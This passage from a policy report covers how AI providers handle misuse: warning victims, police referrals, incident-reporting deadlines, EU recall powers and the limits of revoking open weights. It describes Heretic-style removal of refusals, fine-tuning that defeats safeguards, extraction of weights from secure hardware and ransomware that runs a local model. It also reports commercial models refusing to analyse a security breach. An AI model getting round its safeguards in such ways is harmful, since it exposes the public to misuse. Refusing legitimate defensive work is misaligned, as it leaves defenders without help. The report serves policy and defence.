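The number of victims can also slow the provider down. After breaking into one software company, a ShinyHunters affiliate extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If each warning took an hour, ten people would need 20 hours to reach all 200. The provider could instead warn the software company, which already knows whom to call, and ask it to contact its customers. But a company being extorted may be slow to admit the theft, so the provider may also need help from a government cybersecurity agency.

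Victims of fraud are harder to reach. OpenAI estimated from the Cambodian scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people, but it could not verify reports that some had lost thousands of dollars. A victim's messaging service or bank may be better able to identify and warn them.

### When a provider tells the police

Before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Edelson writes that about a dozen employees reviewed the shooter's account in June 2025, and that some wanted to contact the police but the company's leaders decided against it.

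OpenAI has since relaxed this rule. O'Leary said in February 2026 that the company may now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised Canadian police a direct contact, which should save time once the company decides to refer a case.

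OpenAI had started work on the new criteria "several months" before O'Leary's letter. The shooting took place 16 days before the letter, so the work probably began before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old rule. When a company lowers its threshold, it should check those accounts too, because people who fell just short of the old threshold may still be dangerous.

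OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, an average of at least two a day. The company gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). Without these, nobody outside the company can judge whether the new rule led to more referrals or how many of them helped prevent violence. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027.

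Anthropic has disclosed less about its rules. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which the company voluntarily reported a user's conversations to the police. In one, a San Francisco user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa objects that the company has not published a threshold for either referral.

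The main objection to referrals is that they discourage people from talking honestly. According to AI CERTs, some of OpenAI's reviewers worried that mistaken referrals would deter vulnerable users from seeking help. Someone with violent thoughts but no intention of acting on them may benefit from talking about them, and a novelist may describe a murder in detail. A mistaken referral could bring armed police to either person's door, which the company can't reverse the way it can reverse an account suspension. The danger is greater in countries where the police persecute dissidents or gay people.

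These are good reasons to make referrals rare, but some threats are serious enough to outweigh them. Many US states allow or require therapists to break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone, and people still see therapists. But a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text and an email address. The company can partly make up for this by having trained people review each case, sending the police only the relevant messages, and publishing how often its referrals turn out to be mistaken.

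A provider can also intervene without calling the police. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and it is working on ways to intervene when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. These measures affect many more people than police referrals do, but a mistake does each person much less harm.

Some cases call for specialised channels. If AWS detects apparent images of child sexual abuse on Bedrock, it may block the request and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. The Cambodian case required more care because some of the scammers may have been victims of human trafficking. Their conversations mentioned detention, escape attempts and the risk that trafficked workers would face prosecution. A referral that described everyone in the network as a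 criminal could have harmed people the police should have rescued.

### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

A police referral is usually voluntary, but some laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law and set January 1, 2027, as the date it takes effect. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines.

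| Rule | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | When the company learns that its model was involved |
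| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code: a death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

None of these periods starts before the company notices an attack, so a company that takes three months to notice one and reports it the next day has met every deadline in the table.

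Misuse by a customer rarely triggers the California reporting duty. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The other reportable incidents mostly concern a model that escapes or deceives its developer, or the theft of model weights, which does not include the theft of an API key.

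The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would probably not have qualified as a reportable incident under California's SB 53, because people approved the main steps of the attacks and Anthropic has reported no damage close to $1 billion. The 24-hour deadline does not cover ordinary threats of violence either, because it applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition. Even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, it would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account. The amended New York law uses much of California's definition, so it shortens the deadline without covering much more misuse.

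The European rules cover far more misuse, because a single death can trigger the duty to report if the model directly or indirectly led to it. If someone in France used a chatbot to plan a killing and carried it out, the company behind the model might have ten days to report it after learning of the model's role. A large theft of personal data might also count as a serious breach of fundamental rights, although a company could dispute that. But the duty applies only after harm has occurred, so a company would not have to report a user who is still planning an attack.

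These deadlines are also too long to help with most live incidents, since even two days is many times longer than the breaches that took two or three hours. The reports are more useful afterwards, when a regulator can compare incidents at several companies and notice that the same safeguard keeps failing.

### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to take a model off the market.

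The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk even if no customer has misused the model, provided an evaluation gives it serious and well-founded concern about harm across the EU. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make them binding instead of making the request.

This procedure gives a company more opportunity to answer than Anthropic had in June, when the US government's order arrived a few hours after the first call. It would also take longer, because the Commission would have to gather evidence, possibly test the model and consider the company's reply. Article 93 sets no deadline for finishing. During a fast attack, the Commission would have to rely on the company to act voluntarily.

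The Commission would depend on others to carry out its request. The provider could block European customers on its own API, but it would have to ask AWS, Google and Microsoft to do the same where they control access. Users could try to evade the block through a server outside the blocked region, as Claude's users in China and Russia already do. If the model's weights were open, a recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

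## Withdrawing or revoking released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer use most of the measures in the earlier sections. It can still delete the official download, but in the best-documented attempts, other people's copies survived.

### Why a downloaded model keeps working

A model's weights are numbers stored in one or more files. To run the model, a program loads these numbers into memory and uses them to calculate a response to the user's words. This can all happen on the user's own machine without contacting the developer, so the developer never gets a request it could refuse. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that open models work without an internet connection and that their developers cannot see what people ask them.

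A developer that notices a problem on the evening of a release may already be too late to prevent copying, because the files download quickly. The larger version of VibeVoice, a Microsoft text-to-speech model, is 17.6 GB, which a connection of one gigabit per second can download in under two and a half minutes. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Forkast puts the download at about 1.56 TB. The same connection would need about three and a half hours, and the files would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

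Users can also alter the files by training the model further or by compressing it, which means storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Either change gives the file a new digital fingerprint, so a platform that searches only for exact copies will miss it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that work out a model's ancestry from its weights alone. A platform could use these to find altered copies in its own collection, but not on anyone's private drive.

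Even a very successful appeal to delete a popular model would leave many copies. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. If each download were a separate copy and 99.9% of the owners deleted theirs, more than 3,000 copies would remain from one month's downloads, and any of their owners could upload the model again.

### What the developer can still do

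The quickest measure is to delete the official download. Many people look for a model only there, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending service can make a model much less accessible. A developer can also keep the download but restrict it to approved users, which only works if none of them shares the files. If 1,000 approved users each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

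The developer can ask platforms to remove copies that other people have uploaded. In the United States it would usually send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which shields platforms from liability if they promptly take down infringing material. The developer needs a legal right to forbid the copying, and it may have given up that right if it released the weights deliberately.

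A licence's terms determine whether the developer can end it. Meta's Llama licences let the company end the agreement with anyone who breaks the rules, who must then delete the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, grants irrevocable copyright permission. Meta also chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, an open model from September 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed this as an improvement on the older Llama licences. The change is better for users, but it gives Meta less legal power over altered copies.

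Finally, the developer can publish a safer version. Businesses that want updates and support may switch to it, but people misusing the old version have reason to keep it.

The table gives rough expectations for a popular model whose developer acts soon after release.

| Measure | On the first day | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official download | Stops people who look only there | Newcomers can find copies elsewhere |
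| Restrict the download to approved users | Stops people who do not want to apply | Little effect if anyone has shared the files |
| Ask platforms to remove copies | Removes some of the copies it names | New uploads replace them, and private copies remain |
| End the licence | Careful businesses start looking for a replacement | Most of them have switched, but criminals carry on |
| Publish a safer version | Few people have installed it | Many ordinary users have it, but attackers keep the old one |

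All five measures mainly affect people who were not trying to do harm. They can still be worth taking because they reduce the number of careless users and make the model harder for a beginner to find. They do little against someone who is already using a copy in an attack.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the full weights on 4chan, an online forum. Other people then shared the weights over BitTorrent, where users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central host that could delete them.

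On March 20, an agent for Meta sent GitHub, a code-sharing platform, a notice (Meta, 2023) about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. The next day, GitHub processed the notice and applied it to the original repository and other users' copies of it, 403 in total, because the agent alleged that most of the copies infringed in the same way.

The platform cooperated and responded quickly, but its response removed only one route to the weights. Eleven weeks later, in June, two US senators wrote to Meta to complain that the leak had made the model "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

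Meta had a stronger legal position than a company that releases a model deliberately, because it had never given the public permission to share LLaMA. But its notice relied on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. The technical problem is the same after a leak as after a release, since a leaked file runs just as well as an authorised one.

### WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

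Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on April 15, 2024, and deleted it within hours, though they had not discovered any misuse. In an apology the next day, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had accidentally missed a required step, "toxicity testing", which checks whether a model produces offensive or harmful text.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 after a few hours, but copies stayed online. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Established companies also kept it available. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had launched the larger version at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model up, ran the missing test itself and published the results in *Toxicity test results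 for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. DeepInfra, another hosting company, still listed the smaller version two years later on its page *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024).

Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice in 2025 is closer to a live misuse incident, because the company was reacting to what people were doing with the model. VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, and can imitate a voice from a short recording. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released the model on August 25 and then found people using it in ways that went against its stated purpose. On September 5, it announced that it had removed the code for generating speech. Microsoft did not describe the misuse or say when it noticed the problem, but detecting it, deciding what to do and removing the code took at most eleven days in total.

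Users had already begun to save the model. vibevoice-community (2025), which maintains an unofficial version, records that Microsoft took down the original repository and models on September 4, and that the group made its backup the same day. According to its timeline, Microsoft restored the repository without the code a day later, which may explain why AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* dates the removal to September 5. That page offers a copy of the larger model with the code that Microsoft deleted.

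Microsoft released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. LeeAeron offers another copy on that basis in *VibeVoice 7B* and invites any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a DMCA complaint. Microsoft would have a weak case, because it gave permission to redistribute the model.

About a year after the withdrawal, the larger model was easier to run than when Microsoft released it. The audio.cpp project, which runs speech models on personal computers, was offering a compressed version. In a quick test on a single high-end gaming graphics card, this version produced 52 seconds of speech in roughly nine seconds.

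In July 2026, Microsoft still offered the smaller model in its own *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, where it had 35,100 downloads. Microsoft had removed the code needed to generate speech with that model, but the community's version includes it.

The model's documentation also lists measures against misuse, including a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark in the audio and a log of requests. AEmotion Studio describes all of them as built into the weights, but the log can't be, because a copy running on a private computer doesn't have to send its requests to Microsoft. A watermark may survive in copied software, but someone who can edit the software can also try to remove it.

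### Meta's notice to Heretic

In 2026, Meta tried to remove altered versions of its models. Heretic is a free tool that automatically removes an open model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. AI Signal (2026), a newsletter, summarises a Financial Times report that Heretic did this to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. Heretic's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to modify more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times.

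The Heretic project announced on May 21 that it had received a legal notice on Meta's behalf. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the announcement, reports that the project removed all the altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled. The project also copied its code to a German platform and began work on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single service.

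Meta therefore got what it asked for from the project, but the project's models were only some of those in circulation. The notice did not affect altered versions of other companies' models, and people who had already downloaded an altered Llama model kept it. Heretic itself also remained available. According to the law firm Akerman, GitHub's position is that it permits code with educational value and security benefits even if people could misuse it.

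### Licences that claim a remote switch

Some licences appear to give developers more control than this. Open Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) let people share and modify a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. The OpenRAIL licence used for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, reserves the developer's right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks the licence. Under its terms, users should also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

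This clause permits the developer to switch the model off but provides no way to do so. The software would have to contact the developer and stop when told to. The Stable Diffusion weights contain only numbers and cannot do this. A developer could distribute a program that makes such checks, but users could load the same weights into a different program.

The developer can still enforce the licence in court if it can find the person responsible. This could work against a company that openly sells a service built on the model, because the company is easy to find and has something to lose. It is much less useful against an anonymous fraudster or a foreign army. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited military use.

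### PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment (ransomware). PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open models, to write its attack scripts while it was running. It ran the model through Ollama, a common tool for running models on one's own computers. Researchers at New York University soon identified PromptLock as a prototype they had built for a study, so it demonstrates a method but was not part of a criminal campaign.

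PromptLock had no OpenAI API key or account that OpenAI could shut off. OpenAI had released gpt-oss, the model PromptLock used, three weeks before ESET announced the malware. Removing the model from download on the day of the announcement would not have affected any copy of PromptLock that already had access to it.

Defenders could still act without OpenAI. The model needs about 16 GB of memory, more than many office computers have, so a real attacker might run it on a rented server that infected machines connect to. The hosting company could shut down the server, and the victim could block the connection. Security software could also look for the prompts that PromptLock carried for the model. These measures depend on finding the attacker's server or malware, and each stops only one operation.

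### Designs that would make revocation possible

A developer can still shut off a model after distributing it if the weights don't work on their own. The most secure approach is to encrypt the weights and let them run only on hardware that the developer has verified. After the customer downloads the encrypted file, the customer's processor sends the developer a report identifying itself and the software it is running, signed with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the report is genuine and the customer's licence is valid, the developer's server sends a decryption key that only that processor can open. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory, where the customer should not be able to read them.

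To revoke access, the developer stops issuing keys. A machine with a key can keep running the model until the key expires, so the developer might make keys last only a few hours. The design fails permanently if anyone extracts the unencrypted weights, which need no key. This is a serious weakness because the person the developer wants to lock out may own the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to the computer to extract secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. Casper and colleagues say the specialised hardware would also be a barrier for many users, and they expect such locking to improve safety only in niche applications.

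A cheaper approach is a short-lived licence that the software checks online. The software sends the developer an account or device identifier, and the server returns a signed permission with an expiry date. If the developer revokes the licence, the server stops renewing the permission. If each permission lasts L hours, a customer keeps access for at most L hours after revocation, and for L / 2 hours on average if the revocation comes at a random moment. A 24-hour permission would leave an attacker with 12 more hours on average, enough time to complete a three-hour breach.

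A shorter permission stops attackers sooner but makes honest customers more dependent on the developer's server. With one-hour permissions, a two-hour outage could stop the model for everyone. A week-long permission lets a hospital get through an outage, but an attacker may also keep access for seven days. The check also offers little protection against a skilled user. Unless secure hardware protects the weights, the user can try to copy them from memory or change the program to skip the check.

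A phone or browser maker can instead manage a model on its customers' devices, roughly as Google does with Gemini Nano on Android phones. The operating system downloads and updates the model, and apps send requests to the model through an interface without handling its files. The device exchanges version information with the company's server, and the company can withdraw a model by sending a signed update that replaces or disables it. This could reach most phones within days, because they regularly check for updates, but it would not reach a phone that stays offline. An owner who breaks the phone's protections may also be able to copy the model out.

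Casper and colleagues describe two further designs. In the first, the customer runs most of the model and the developer runs the rest. Their computers exchange intermediate results for every piece of text the model generates, so the developer can revoke access by no longer running its part. These exchanges slow the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the developer's part if it is small. The second design uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes an encrypted model but only the developer can prepare inputs for it, so it can revoke access by refusing to prepare any more. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 is tens of thousands of times larger.

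None of these arrangements is an open release in the usual sense. With locked hardware, researchers cannot inspect the weights or run them on a machine of their choice. With an online licence, the developer decides each day whether the customer may continue. A managed model answers requests from apps, but its users cannot freely retrain or share it. Casper and colleagues say the same of hardware locking, split models and homomorphic encryption, and treat them as possible intermediate steps before a full release. During such a step, the developer can look for misuse and improve its safeguards while it is still able to cut off access, which it cannot do after publishing ordinary weights.

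### Safeguards that must survive modification

Because a developer cannot update a copy it does not control, any protection has to be in the weights from the start. Publishing classifiers alongside a model is useful, but users can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not much better, because users can remove the refusals. NPR found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose owners had used one common method to do this, up from about 600 in 2024.

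*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article about a pilot study by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports how 27 models responded to requests for help with terrorism. The safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3, so an open model can be as cautious as a closed one when it is released. But two models whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The article also notes that people have stripped the safeguards from large open models within days of release, although this can make a model less capable.

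Researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards are harder to remove, for instance by simulating an attacker's changes during training. They often measure a safeguard's durability by how many further training steps it withstands, each of which slightly adjusts the weights. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. A step can use several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the outside tests are clearly less encouraging. Defences that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge.

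A more promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. According to Casper and colleagues, some models built this way have resisted thousands of steps of harmful retraining. In 2025, a team led by Kyle O'Brien filtered out material on biological threats using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though the filter also discarded many harmless documents.

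How well filtering works depends on the subject and the method. It appears to work best when it removes a broad area of science, and it does little to stop a model from being offensive or complying with harmful requests. One attempt to filter gpt-oss was ineffective. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because a model that knows nothing about attacks would be little use to defenders.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can also get it from the user. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers included a relevant text in the prompt. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps can take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable training data, though nobody yet knows how much of a barrier that is.

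A developer should therefore test the model that attackers could make, as well as the one it plans to publish. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high capability. Such a test is useful even if the safeguards fail, because it measures what the model can do without them. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

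### The dispute over irreversibility

Some supporters of open models see it as an advantage that providers cannot switch off released weights. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access to the model in a single evening because of a dispute they had no part in. A company running Kimi K2.7 on its own computers did not face that risk. *Guardrails Under Test* argues for stricter testing but also recognises that open models let states and institutions run capable systems on their own computers and under their own laws.

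Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI may say, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power forever. His concern about concentrated power is reasonable, but it doesn't justify making every model available without safeguards. An independent public body could set some of the limits instead of the companies.

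Open weights also let outside researchers study how a model works internally and keep testing the same version for years, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model in the middle of an experiment. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a nearly state-of-the-art model. Research on open models has also produced many of the defences that developers might use in them.

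Defenders also have practical reasons to want open weights. Hugging Face's staff turned to the open model GLM 5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse the July 2026 break-in. Using it also kept sensitive data about the attack on their own systems, according to the security company ThreatDown. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) cites the case as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out the irony that a Chinese open model helped Hugging Face while the United States was debating whether to ban open weights.

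The break-in is good evidence that defenders need a model that will not refuse in an emergency, but weaker evidence that developers should publish their most capable models without delay. GLM 5.2 was already available at the time, and might still have been if it had been tested for a few more months before release. A closed provider could also meet some of the need by approving security teams in advance, although those teams would still have to send it their data.

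The case for stricter testing is that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model after publishing it, whereas delaying a safe model for three months deprives people of its benefits only for that time. Özcan and colleagues accept that open models had not yet caused widespread catastrophic misuse, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models keep control of access to them.

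Suppose there is a probability p that a model is dangerous and a probability d that further tests would reveal it. If publishing a dangerous model would cause harm worth H, and the delay costs the public B, testing is worthwhile on average when:

p × d × H > B

With p at 2%, d at 50% and H at $10 billion, the tests are worth running if the delay costs no more than $100 million in benefits. Much of the disagreement about open models is about the size of H. As with switching off a model, only the extra harm counts, so H is small if attackers can already download an equally capable model or soon will be able to. The first open model with a dangerous new ability therefore needs the most careful testing.

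This reasoning becomes risky if every developer assumes that a rival will publish a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose common standards under which developers would open a model only after showing that it is safe enough, with stricter requirements for more capable models. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI also puts more weight on safeguards before release, because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

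Some companies already keep their strongest models closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open's weights in October but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. According to Akerman, Meta's safety framework also rules out publicly releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk. Meta makes that judgment itself, so the policy depends on how well the company tests its models.

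A developer can also learn about a model's weaknesses by offering it only through an API before releasing the weights. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. The British and American government testing bodies examined the hosted version and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. In their simulated attack, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Eleven days is very little time to find such a weakness, fix it and test the fix, and after July 27 Moonshot could no longer add safeguards to downloaded copies.
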